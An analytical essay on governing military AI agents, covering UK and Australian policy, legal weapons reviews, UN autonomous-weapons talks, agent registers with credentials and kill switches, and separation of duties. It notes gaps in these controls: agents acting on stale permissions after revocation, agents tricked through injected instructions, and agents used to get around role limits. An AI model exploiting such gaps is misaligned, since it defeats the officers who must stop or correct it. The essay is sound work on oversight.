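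JSP 936 requires a safe halt to the development or use of an AI system that is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk. A system in operation that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level". This goes further than Directive 3000.09, which has no clause for withdrawing an approval. But JSP 936 does not name the person who orders the halt. A brigade commander could presumably do so under ordinary command authority, and an operator could switch the agent off. JSP 936 also does not specify whose decision would prevail if the senior officer wanted to stop the river agent and the brigade commander wanted to keep it running.

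The ministry called many of the requirements an "aiming point or ideal end state" because it was still developing the tools needed to meet them. A 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the practical difficulties. According to a summary by the news aggregator Pulse Augur, the report suggests that assurance methods need further development.

### Australia: the commander remains accountable

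Australia's Department of Defence published its policy on the responsible use of AI in March 2026. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, the policy requires uses of AI to be lawful, follow principles based on Australian values, and have controls in proportion to the risk. The article, written from an officer's perspective, accepts the policy as sound but argues that it does not yet define the standard a commander must meet when acting on an AI recommendation.

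The author imagines an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation at 2:47 in the morning, with a stated confidence of 0.94. An ally supplied the model, and an allied intelligence team that the commander has never met spent sixteen hours studying the target. The commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for the legal adviser. The commander asks whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, and has no written procedure for finding out.

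In this account, Australian law holds the commander responsible for the strike even though the commander neither built nor reviewed the model and cannot fully audit it. Accountability therefore does not pass to the software or to the ally who supplied it. But a commander can exercise little judgment over a recommendation without knowing how the model was tested or when it last changed. An investigator would also need a record of who delegated the decision to the commander and within what limits.

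The article suggests procedures that would produce parts of such a record. An operator would read out the model's name, its confidence and the origin of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each item before authorising a strike. A second named authority would have to approve strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm, and could also have to approve any strike recommended by an ally's system. Units would write down who held each power and how long the second approval could delay a strike. These are proposals for units to try, not Australian policy, and the second approval would be hard to fit into ninety seconds.

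Britain's approach is more useful for deciding whether an agent should enter service, because it links risk to particular approvers. The Australian article deals with what an officer should do when an approved agent produces a doubtful answer and there is little time to check it, a later problem that JSP 936 also leaves largely open.

### What is known about China, Israel and Ukraine

The public record on these three countries shows much more about what their forces build or use than about who approves it. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* takes its evidence on China mostly from a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022. The requests show work on AI that pilots uncrewed combat vehicles, responds to cyberattacks and identifies targets to strike, but not which office can refuse or withdraw such a system.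 China has at times supported some kind of international ban on autonomous weapons, but its position has been ambiguous enough to allow this work to continue.

Israel's Lavender system is better known because of a dispute over its use in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* and its partner Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that soldiers approved Lavender's recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it did not replace human analysis, and that the published figures were baseless. The Cove points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter because the military's procedures were either inadequate or not documented well enough to withstand independent review. Neither the report nor the military's reply identifies an official who approved Lavender for service or could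 have revoked that approval.

Ukraine's defence ministry announces when it has approved particular drones and ground robots for its forces. The announcements mainly concern equipment and give little indication of who approves a new version of the AI model inside a drone. Ukraine has good reason to keep that secret in wartime. These countries may still check such systems, but outsiders cannot tell how independent or thorough any checks are.

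### Legal reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state that has joined the protocol to determine whether using its own new weapons, means or methods of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers usually do this with technical and medical advice, but Article 36 does not prescribe a procedure, and states do not have to publish the result. No international body can overrule a state that finds its own weapon lawful. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though American policy requires a legal review of weapons.

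Article 36 clearly applies to the armed river drones. It may also apply to the river agent that only recommends targets, but lawyers disagree about when decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare. It does not apply to an agent that fills in travel claims, because that agent is neither.

Lawyers can review a conventional artillery shell once and expect later shells to behave much like it. An agent is harder to review because its behaviour can change after the review. Suppose lawyers approve the armed drones partly because tests show that the agent mistakes 2% of fishing boats for military craft. The supplier then replaces the model, and that error rate rises to 9%. The drones look the same and attack the same category of target, but the lawyers based their approval partly on tests of the old model.

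Approving the drones within measurable limits would be better than repeating the legal review after every update. A new review each time would give the strongest protection, but it would delay repairs just as repeated senior reviews would. If a new version passed the original tests and still misidentified no more than 2% of boats, the existing review could remain valid. If it failed, or if the brigade wanted to use the drones against a new kind of target, lawyers would have to review them again. These limits only work if the tests cover the errors that matter, and lawyers would need enough technical help to judge whether they do.

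JSP 936 provides part of this method. After an update, testers must check the AI's existing behaviour as well as whatever the update was meant to change. Teams must also seek legal advice at the start of a project and at relevant later stages, but JSP 936 does not expressly require a new Article 36 review after every failed test. In Australia, The Cove proposes that the department publish a trigger for a new review of in-service AI that supports targeting decisions.

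### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Without taking over national approvals, an international body could agree on definitions, set minimum standards for national reviews, collect declarations from states, or investigate accidents. A much stronger body could inspect software and forbid its use. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) notes that there were no binding international rules specific to military AI as of July 2025, although groups of states had agreed on voluntary principles.

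Voluntary agreements have lost support among major military powers. Hiebert reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a plan for responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the agreement meant to put such ideas into practice, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused.

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The armed river drones would fit this description, but the river agent would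 not while an officer chose the targets and ordered the guns to fire. An agent that defends a computer network would not fit either. Even a strong treaty with this scope would therefore not cover most of the agents now in American service.

The experts' work was not binding either. Turkey said it would accept their final report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

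The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). Stop Killer Robots gave a similar count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which the campaign published halfway through the conference. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

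*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. It began as a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. By Friday night, supporters had offered an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

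The states agreed to spend up to two years developing an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers it a failure that leaves Russia and the United States with a veto. Løvold seems more accurate about binding rules, because the objections that weakened the mandate can also block the final text. The talks could still produce shared definitions or a common standard for weapons reviews, which would have some value even without legal force.

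States could also negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. This let willing states agree on strong rules without waiting for everyone. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons reached this way might influence their behaviour through public pressure and the demands of allies, but it could not compel them to declare an agent or switch one off.

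### What the UN arms register can and cannot teach

The closest precedent for an international list is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991. Each year the UN asks governments to report their exports and imports of major weapons in seven categories, including tanks, warships and combat aircraft. Governments can add information about weapons they already hold or buy from their own industry. Reporting is voluntary, and no inspector checks the reports.

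More than 170 states have reported to the register at least once. The number reporting each year peaked at over 120 in the early 2000s, but had fallen by more than half by the late 2010s. The register shows that states will disclose some military information without a binding treaty, particularly about sales that are hard to hide anyway, but that many stop reporting when there are no consequences for not doing so.

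Even without inspectors, the arms register allows a partial check. If one state reports selling forty tanks and the buyer reports thirty, anyone can see the difference. Satellites may also spot the tanks. An agent that an army builds and uses at home has no foreign buyer to report it. Agents, unlike tanks, can also be copied, so governments would have to agree whether an agent and its fifty copies counted as one agent or fifty-one.

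The register covers some armed drones, but it counts aircraft, not the software that controls them. A drone that waits for a pilot's command and an otherwise identical one that chooses its own targets could appear as the same item, and an inspector who examined both might not see the difference.

Cryptography could help with the narrower problem of checking which software an agent was running. A state could deposit a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the agent's exact software, without revealing the software. If the agent later killed civilians, investigators with access to the drone could check whether it was running the declared version. But almost any update would change the fingerprint. A matching fingerprint also would not show how the agent behaves or prove that the state has no undeclared agents.

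An international register should therefore start with facts that states can disclose without exposing their software. Governments could declare which office approves autonomous weapons, whether a legal review is compulsory, and how many types of weapon have passed it. These declarations would be hard to verify fully, but journalists, legislators and allies could at least compare them with what armed forces buy and use.

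### Which register allies should share

States have strong reasons to keep the full record at national level. A state can order its own officers to register an agent, punish them if they don't, and inspect software that a foreign government would not be allowed to see. The record would also contain secrets that an enemy could exploit. For example, an enemy who knew that the river agent loses track of vehicles under trees could use tree cover to avoid it. The weakness of a national register is that the state judges its own conduct, and a government may be reluctant to record that its agent killed foreign civilians.

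Allies have a practical reason to share some of that information. Suppose a British unit joins the American brigade on the river and begins to receive the river agent's target lists. Under JSP 936, the unit's Responsible AI Senior Officer, acting through local delegates, must be satisfied that the agent meets British policy and have a statement of ethical assurance. The officer can hardly do this without test results, the limits of the agent's authorisation, and notice of any change to its model.

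The British rules are less demanding when Britain shares its own AI with a partner. The senior officer "should" be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with British policy. In JSP 936, "should" marks recommended practice rather than a duty, which is marked by "must". This is understandable, because Britain has less control over how an ally uses the software. But an agent that carries a British assurance statement could operate under rules that Britain would not accept for its own forces.

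The allies define human control differently. The United States asks for appropriate levels of human judgment, and Britain for "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. NATO has its own principles on judgment and human responsibility. According to The Cove, Australian commanders working in coalitions in practice follow whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool. If so, the choice of supplier can determine which standard applies, a question that Australian commanders and lawyers ought to answer themselves.

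NATO could reduce this problem by agreeing on common tests. When the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A certificate would save each ally from repeating every test, but an ally would still have to check its own law and the intended use.

A register shared among allies could list only the agents that enter a joint operation or send information into one. Each entry could give the accountable officer, the current version, the permitted actions and any suspension. Allies could keep details of weaknesses in separate restricted files. Even a short list would attract spies, but without one the joint commander might not know who answers for allied agents at work in the headquarters.

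If the river agent starts to flag fishing boats again, Britain cannot revoke its American authorisation, but the British unit can reject its target lists, cut off its British video feeds and block its access to British guns. Those actions might not stop the agent altogether if it also controls American drones.

The joint commander is well placed to suspend an agent throughout a coalition operation, provided the allies have agreed to this beforehand. States that lend forces to a coalition usually keep ultimate command over them, so they should say expressly whether the joint commander may suspend their agents. A sensible arrangement would let any ally immediately block an agent from that ally's own systems, let the joint commander suspend it throughout the operation, and leave revocation to the state that authorised it. That state would have to tell the others before switching the agent back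 on, and each ally could still refuse to work with the agent.

Some governments will object that an ally could then disable an important capability in the middle of a battle. That is a real drawback, especially if the agent is helping to shoot down missiles. The allies could list such agents in advance and name a substitute for each, or require the joint commander to weigh the danger of a sudden halt. They would find it harder to agree on these exceptions after an agent had made a mistake.

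### AULA: a register that checks the law as agents act

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a more ambitious design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The Australian legal proposal is mainly for the wider economy but also addresses defence. Its definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons and copies that one agent makes of another.

Blycha and colleagues argue that existing technical systems can establish that an agent exists and has access to a computer, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the authority to let it act. Under AULA, an independent register would link each agent to at least one identified legal person, such as a company. A cryptographic link would also tie the agent to a "smart legal instrument", a set of legal terms that a computer can evaluate while the agent works. The instrument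 could take account of the legislation and court decisions in force when the agent acts. AULA also includes a "legal kill switch" that ends an agent's authority.

AULA would handle some parts of the river example well. The instrument could enforce the authorisation's limits on drones, area and time. If the second brigade copied the agent for use over a city, the drones' control system could reject the copy because it had no registration or authority of its own. After an accident, investigators could look up the legal person behind the agent without first tracing a chain of suppliers and military units.

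For an armed force, though, a legal person may be too broad a category. If the register lists the Commonwealth of Australia as the responsible party, a victim may know whom to sue, but an investigator won't know which officer approved the river agent. AULA's defence proposals therefore include an accountable officer within the chain of command and treat a mission plan as a smart legal instrument. A military version of the register would have to record both the state and the officer, and update the officer's name whenever command changed.

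The law of war is also harder to put into computer-readable terms than a map boundary. A computer can check whether a drone is within forty kilometres of a point, but even commanders and lawyers with the same facts may disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If another AI model makes that assessment, the armed force has to test and approve that model as well. It would be safer to use AULA to enforce clear prohibitions automatically and leave contested judgments to people.

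In combat, if the drones had to consult a distant register before each action, an enemy could disable them by jamming the connection. If they relied on a stored copy of the instrument, they could keep acting after an official had revoked their authority. Short-lived permissions would limit that risk but make the drones more vulnerable to jamming. An independent register of military agents would also be a valuable target for hackers, so defence would probably need a separate register, with access for cleared inspectors from outside the armed forces.

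Coalitions would add conflicts between legal instruments. The American instrument might allow the river agent to send a target to the guns while the British one forbade it. The allies could program the system to follow the stricter rule wherever British people, data or weapons were involved. AULA gives allies a way to enforce such an agreement quickly, but they would still have to negotiate it and choose someone they all trusted to run the register. Blycha and colleagues leave open the register's governance, the threats it must withstand and its testing in practice.

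## What the register must record, and when an agent must be registered again

The registrar has to decide what counts as one agent before the register can help a commander, an ally or an investigator. The register could list AI models, configured agents (models together with their instructions, tools, data and permissions), running copies or missions. It is probably most practical for people to approve one entry for each military unit's use of a configured agent, and for software to record the running copies under that entry.

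### What counts as one agent

Suppose the river agent does well and the army runs 200 copies of it, all using the same model, on three networks. A training school runs 120 copies on an unclassified network, where they watch recorded video. Ten brigades run six copies each on a secret network, and these copies can redirect drones. A headquarters runs the last 20 on a network it shares with allies, where they summarise reports.

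If the registrar lists models, all copies of a model share one entry. An engineer who finds a flaw in the model knows that everything built on it is suspect, but can't tell from the entry which copies control drones or which officer answers for them.

A register that lists configured agents would have three entries, because the school, the brigades and the headquarters each use a different set-up. This suits testers, who test one set-up at a time. But all ten brigades would share an entry, and no single officer could answer for what ten commanders do with the agent.

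A register of missions would have twelve entries, each with its own place, end date and responsible officer. An engineer who found a fault in the link to the drones would have to search every mission description to learn which agents used it.

An entry for every running copy of an agent would let an investigator identify the copy that sent a drone over a village at 3 a.m. But if 200 copies were each replaced every eight hours, the register would gain 600 entries a day, or 54,000 in ninety days, which is more than officials could read before approving them.

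*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests a way to combine two of these levels. Each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, would have an identifier linked to information that other people can look up. The paper compares this to aircraft, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about other Boeing 747s.

Officials in an armed force could approve twelve entries, one for each unit's use of a particular set-up. Software would add the 200 copies automatically. Engineers could still search the register by model and tool to find every agent with the same flaw. The ten brigades could share a test report, which would save much of the extra work. If another brigade copied the agent for use in a city, that use would need a thirteenth entry.

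### A sample entry

The table shows an invented entry for one brigade's use of the river agent. The permitted actions, area and expiry date come from the authorisation, which the register keeps with the entry.

| Field | Entry | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | RA-0417, with copies 001 to 006 | Investigators confuse this brigade's agent with another brigade's |
| Sponsor | Intelligence section, 4th Brigade | The agent keeps running after the unit that wanted it has left |
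| Accountable officer | Maj. Ellen Marsh; a successor must sign before taking over | After an accident, each office points to another |
| Model and version | Version 4.2, with a digital fingerprint of the approved files | The supplier replaces the model and nobody notices |
| Tools | Video reader 2.1; drone link 1.4 | The agent gains a new way to act |
| Data | Three drone feeds; map of crossings dated 20 February 2027 | The agent relies on an old map or reads files it should not see |
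| Permitted actions | Flag vehicles and boats; redirect three drones. It may not pass locations to the artillery | Staff gradually widen the agent's job without asking |
| Area | Forty kilometres of river, marked on a map | A drone follows a vehicle into a town |
| Expiry date | 30 May 2027, ninety days after authorisation | A temporary permission becomes permanent through neglect |
| Test evidence | 11 of 1,000 fishing boats mistaken for military craft, in clear weather; the limit is 2% | A commander trusts the agent in conditions that nobody tested |
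| Approvals | Each official's name, the date and what the official approved | An official later claims to have approved something narrower |
| Dissents | A tester objected that there was no trial in fog; the approving official's reply | A warning is lost when staff change |
| Contact who can revoke | A duty officer and a deputy, with a number that someone answers at all hours | People notice a fault but cannot find anyone with the power to act on it |

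The test evidence needs to include the number of trials as well as the error rate. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would make 11 or fewer mistakes in 1,000 trials in only about one in fifty such tests, so that result is good evidence that the true rate is lower. One mistake in 100 trials is a similar error rate but much weaker evidence, because an agent with a true rate of 2% would do at least that well about two times in five.

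Recording dissents may make some testers keep quiet, because an objection could follow them for years, and may lead others to object to everything to protect themselves. Dissents are still worth recording, because an officer who takes over in foggy weather needs to know that all the trials took place in clear weather.

American teams already have to collect some of this information. The Pentagon's September 2026 software rules, which Harper described, require teams that use AI to generate or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use. That record would help fill in two or three of the register's fields, but it would not show where an agent is working or whom to call when it goes wrong.

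### Earlier proposals and what people have built

The idea of an identifier for agents predates the use of agents in the armed forces. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed a simple version, in which some of an agent's outputs, such as a purchase, would carry a marker showing that an agent was involved and perhaps which one. An "agent card" would give further information, and the identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

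*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes two uses of agent identifiers that matter to an armed force. People responding to an incident could look up the agent involved, and they could act against that agent alone, much as an operating system uses a process number to restrict one program. The paper also warns that attackers could steal identifiers, or use them to choose which agents and users to attack.

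An identifier must also work wherever someone needs to look it up. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can refer to, and recommends a way to translate between them. In the river example, the headquarters' 20 copies would need numbers that allies could look up, while the brigades' copies could use numbers that work only inside the secret network.

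Working registries exist, though mostly for civilian use. *AICID* (2026) presents a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to research. Each system gets a permanent number and a public profile with its name, type, model and version, human operator and published work. This is enough to credit an author, but an armed force would also need to record the agent's permitted actions, its expiry date and who can revoke its authorisation. AICID's minimum record includes none of these. Many software companies are also building agent registries, according to *Back to the Future* (2026), a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

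NIST is still working out what to recommend. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which information an agent's identity must include and whether that information should be fixed or change with the task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that they received more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and opened an online hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but it does not appear to have published the project's planned practical guide. For military agents, a sensible approach is to keep the entry number fixed and let the credential change with the task.

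### How an entry controls a running agent

A register entry is of little use if the software on the network can differ from it. The Pentagon's identity systems already cover "non-person entities", meaning devices and software with their own identities. *User Pillar*, part of the National Security Agency's zero trust guidance, tells military organisations to inventory their accounts, check the inventory against system logs to find any that are missing, and deny access to users who are not on it. In an illustrative scenario in the guidance, an attacker tries the stolen password of a contractor who has left, and fails because the account is no longer on the approved list. An abandoned agent with a working credential would pose the same danger.

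*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with help from cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives similar advice for agents. It recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a trusted registry, regularly comparing that registry with the agents actually running, and blocking any agent or key that is not listed.

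For the river agent, this could work as follows:

1. The testers sign the approved software cryptographically, so that any later change to the files is detectable.
2. When a copy starts, the server calculates the software's fingerprint and sends it to an identity service, which compares it with the register.
3. If the two match, the service issues a credential that names the entry and the copy and lasts for an hour.
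4. The drones' control system checks the credential and the permitted actions before it obeys a command.
5. The control system logs the command under the copy's number, in a log that the agent cannot alter.
6. Every night, a program compares the register with the list of running agents. It reports any agent without an entry and any entry whose agent has stopped running.

Much of the technology exists. Booth and colleagues list several standards that could help, including SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software, and OAuth, which gives a program limited access to a service. Short-lived credentials matter because, as NIST points out, anyone who obtains an ordinary long-lived key can use it.

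Some gaps would remain. The army can calculate a fingerprint only for files it holds. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the army may see only a version name. It would then need a contract that requires notice of changes, and testers who regularly repeat a sample of the tests. An agent that runs on a Marine's laptop and uses the Marine's own account is also hard to register centrally. An enemy could also trick an agent that holds a valid credential. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how an attacker can give instructions to a trusted agent that has more access than the attacker does. The logs then look legitimate because the trusted agent did carry out the actions.

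American identity systems are not ready for agents on this scale. Nextgov's *Federal zero trust faces challenges with AI agents* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the federal framework treats non-person entities as devices and service accounts, and that this category was not designed for software that sets its own sub-goals. Under the zero-trust plan of the Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO), military organisations begin by issuing, managing and revoking credentials by hand, which could not keep up with GenAI.mil.

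The department is trying to replace its central identity system. Its network agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), asked companies in November 2026 to propose a prototype (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). DISA said that the present system had fragmented directories, authorisation methods that could not take account of changing circumstances, and a link between the services' systems that caused "severe latency". DISA has until September 2027 to provide a system for networks up to the secret level. Agents on top-secret networks will need something else, perhaps the identity service that the intelligence agencies planned to test.

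The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Army's network-defence agents and Agent Network's targeting agents clearly go beyond that. The advice is general and does not bind the armed forces, but the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, co-wrote it.

### When a change needs a new entry

An agent should get a new entry, with a new number, new tests and new approvals, whenever a change might have led the approving official to decide differently. For an armed agent, the legal triggers for a new senior review would also apply. An amendment instead adds the change to the existing entry, which keeps its approvals and expiry date.

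Four kinds of change matter most:

- **Model:** The measurable limits suggested for legal reviews would work here too, so a version that exceeds one needs a new entry. So does a version that gains an ability that nobody tested, or behaves in a way that the official did not consider.
- **Tools and data:** A tool that lets the agent do something new requires a new entry, whereas a repaired version of an old tool requires only a test. New data can matter as much as a new tool. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources. If the river agent gained access to phone records, it could identify the people in the boats.
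- **Targets:** Any new category of people or objects requires a new entry, even if the agent only flags them for an officer. The registrar can record the removal of a category as an amendment.
- **Environment:** The agent needs a new entry if the place, season or enemy's methods differ substantially from those in the tests. Other agents are part of the environment too, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend testing an agent both with and without them.

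Testers should compare each version with the version the official approved. If they compared it only with the previous version and allowed the error rate to rise by 0.3 percentage points each time, five updates could raise the river agent's error rate from 1.1% to 2.6%, well over its limit, even though every update passed its test.

A supplier might release what it calls a routine update to improve the river agent's planning. The new version still mistakes 11 of the 1,000 fishing boats for military craft, and its permissions are unchanged. But when the old version was unsure about a boat, it sent a drone for one more look, whereas the new one has the drone follow the boat for an average of fourteen minutes. The update needs a new entry because the agent now tracks individual fishermen and leaves other parts of the river unwatched, and the official approved neither. Testers would notice the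 problem only if they recorded what the agent did with the drones as well as how it labelled the boats.

Now suppose the model keeps labelling a local type of ferry as a landing craft, so the supplier retrains it slightly. The new version identifies the ferries correctly and misidentifies nine of the 1,000 fishing boats. It uses the drones as before and does no worse on any other test. The registrar should amend the entry with the new version number, fingerprint and test report. A full new registration would delay the fix, and the official would have nothing new to decide.

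These rules give the supplier an incentive to train its model on the test videos. Testers should therefore keep the videos secret and replace some of them regularly. They would also run the approved version on the new videos to keep the comparison fair.

### Agents that start other agents

The river agent might start a helper for each of its three video feeds. The agent's 60 copies across the ten brigades would then run 180 helpers. Approving each one separately would be impractical, but a register that left them out would not show which helper misread a video.

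The entry could instead list the kinds of helper that the agent may start, what each may do, and how many may run at once. Whenever the agent started one, the identity service would record the helper's own number, task, permissions and end time, along with the copy of the agent that started it and the person responsible. A helper that only watched video would receive no credential for the drones. The identity service would refuse a credential to any helper of a kind not on the list.

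Nextgov argues for a similar approach, with a cryptographic record of each hand-off and fewer permissions at every step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let agents pass on authority without approval only if there is a recorded chain of grants and an expiry time. NIST describes "transaction tokens", a standard still in development, which would carry the limits of the original permission along a chain of people and agents.

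Sometimes the river agent would call on someone else's agent, such as the air force's weather agent. The weather agent should keep its own entry and its own accountable officer. The log would record both entry numbers, so an investigator could tell whether a bad decision began with the forecast or with the river agent's use of it. Such logs grow quickly and much of their content is repetitive, so a short, searchable record of each hand-off would be more useful than a complete transcript alone.

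### How earlier inventories have fared

In January 2021 the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of today's AI office, began an AI inventory that Congress had demanded. By April it had found 685 projects and budget lines. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) lists about 232 projects for the Army and about 215 for the Navy.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that the list left out classified projects and those paid for from operations and maintenance budgets. The center had relied on searchable electronic budget documents, and many of the documents for those projects were not searchable. The center could not estimate how many projects were missing. GAO also surveyed 39 defence organisations and found no consistent definition of AI or method of tracking it. AI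 built into a larger system was especially hard to find, and the budget rules exempted many programs inside weapon systems from separate reporting.

GAO recommended a high-level roadmap for completing the inventory, and later closed that recommendation because the Pentagon had supplied one. The closure does not show that the inventory is complete. GAO's recommendation that the department define who is responsible for what in its AI work remains open, and the department had not published the necessary directive by August 2025. A later GAO audit found incomplete data in civilian agencies' inventories too.

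A budget search would be even less effective for agents, because an agent that a sergeant builds on GenAI.mil in an afternoon has no budget line. The armed forces could make registration a condition of getting a credential, so that an unlisted agent cannot reach military systems. But if registration takes weeks, people will let agents use their personal accounts instead, and the register will miss the agents that are hardest to trace.

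The amount of paperwork should therefore depend on what an agent can do. GenAI.mil could automatically create a short entry for each office agent, listing its builder, model, data, users and expiry date. An agent that can command equipment, change a network or influence the choice of targets would need the full entry and a human decision.

The definition should also depend on what the software does rather than its name. The Pentagon issued a common AI vocabulary in 2023, but the switch to "super intelligence" has already made it outdated, and NIST's project page now refers to "SI agents". A rule that covers any software that pursues a goal by taking actions on a military system would still apply after a change of name.

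### Who may read the register

An enemy could learn more from a complete register than from any single entry. The whole list might reveal, for example, which parts of a border had no agents. But too much secrecy can also cause harm. If the brigade isn't allowed to know that the river agent performs poorly in fog, it will trust the agent in those conditions.

The register should show different parts of an entry to different readers. Anyone who may encounter the agent on a network should be able to see its number, its accountable officer, whether it is suspended, and how to reach someone who can stop it. The brigade's operators and commanders also need its permissions, its limits and its known weaknesses. Testers, investigators and inspectors need the whole entry, including the dissents and logs. The register should also record who views which parts of an entry.

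The three networks complicate this, because an unclassified register cannot hold secret entries. The army could keep a register on each network and copy entries upward, so that only the most secure network held the full list. The Marine Corps will face this problem if its registry grows. It planned to develop the registry at a hackathon held entirely at the unclassified level (Marine Corps, 2026).

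Some programmes are so secret that the registrar may not be cleared to know about them. Such a programme could keep its own register entries, provided that at least one inspector outside the programme can read them. Otherwise the agents with the least outside scrutiny would also be missing from the register.

Legislators can oversee secret entries through committees with the necessary clearances. The Pentagon sent its 2021 inventory to the congressional defence committees, and GAO wrote a sensitive report on it in February 2022 and released a public version a month later. The public version omitted the inventory's definitions of AI and details of its method. Outsiders therefore know that the Pentagon counted 685 projects but cannot check exactly what it counted.

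Armed forces could publish more than that without exposing any particular agent. They could report how many agents can command equipment, how many have expired entries, and how many the nightly comparison found running without an entry. The last figure would be especially useful because it would give outsiders some idea of how many agents the register was missing.

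## How roles and permissions are divided among people and agents

A register entry lists what an agent may do. Someone must write that list and someone must be able to cancel it, and for an armed drone these should be different people. Large organisations usually assign such powers by role. This works well for the people around an agent, but less well for the agent itself, whose permissions should change with its task, its surroundings and the evidence that it is safe.

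### The standard model

Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles, so nobody holds a permission directly. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defined the parts of the model. According to NIST, the model became an American national standard in 2004 and has uses in fields from health care to defence.

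A sergeant who supervises the river brigade's drones, for example, is a user. "Drone operator" is a role, meaning a job with its own authority and responsibility. "Redirect drone 2" is a permission, because it joins an operation (redirect) to an object (drone 2). A session begins when the sergeant logs on and activates the operator role. If the sergeant is also an instructor, the instructor's permissions stay off until the sergeant activates that role too. Constraints limit which roles one person may hold and which they may activate together.

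The advantage of roles is mostly administrative. When the sergeant moves to another brigade, someone removes one role instead of finding and removing forty separate permissions. Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it.

Ferraiolo and colleagues defined a user as a human being for simplicity, but noted that the definition could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". Under the wider definition, the river agent could hold its own role, such as "river watcher", with permission to read three video feeds.

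### Separation of duties

Separation of duties stops one person from gaining enough power to commit a fraud, or make a disastrous mistake, alone. The standard model expresses it as a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of conflicting roles and n is a whole number of at least 2. For every user u, the following must hold:

number of roles in rs that u holds < n

Nobody may hold n or more of the conflicting roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of an organisation that splits purchasing into four roles and forbids anyone to hold three of them. Misuse then requires several people to collude. To make collusion less likely, Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend giving the roles to people with different skills or divergent interests.

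This version is static because it limits which roles a person may hold, whereas a dynamic constraint limits which roles a person may activate at the same time. A captain might be qualified to command a watch and to operate drones, and a small brigade may need the captain for either job. A dynamic constraint would let the captain do each on different nights, but would stop them from both approving a mission as commander and flying it as operator in the same session.

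Role hierarchies can undermine these rules. If the software treats the brigade commander as senior to every other role in the brigade, the commander inherits all their permissions, including permission to amend the register if the registrar works there. The standard model deals with this by counting inherited roles as well as assigned ones, but it can't stop a colonel who holds no forbidden role from using rank to pressure a captain who does.

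A person can also use an agent to get around limits on which roles one user may hold. For example, the head of the intelligence section, who may not edit the register, could build an agent that is allowed to edit it. One person would then control both roles, even though they are assigned to two users. When applying these limits, an army should therefore count an agent's roles together with those of whoever directs it.

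### Who does what for the armed river drones

The table shows how the powers over the armed version of the river drones are divided among invented holders. It covers only one brigade's use of this type of weapon, after the senior review has approved it.

| Role | Holder | What the role permits | Roles the same person may not hold | Why they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
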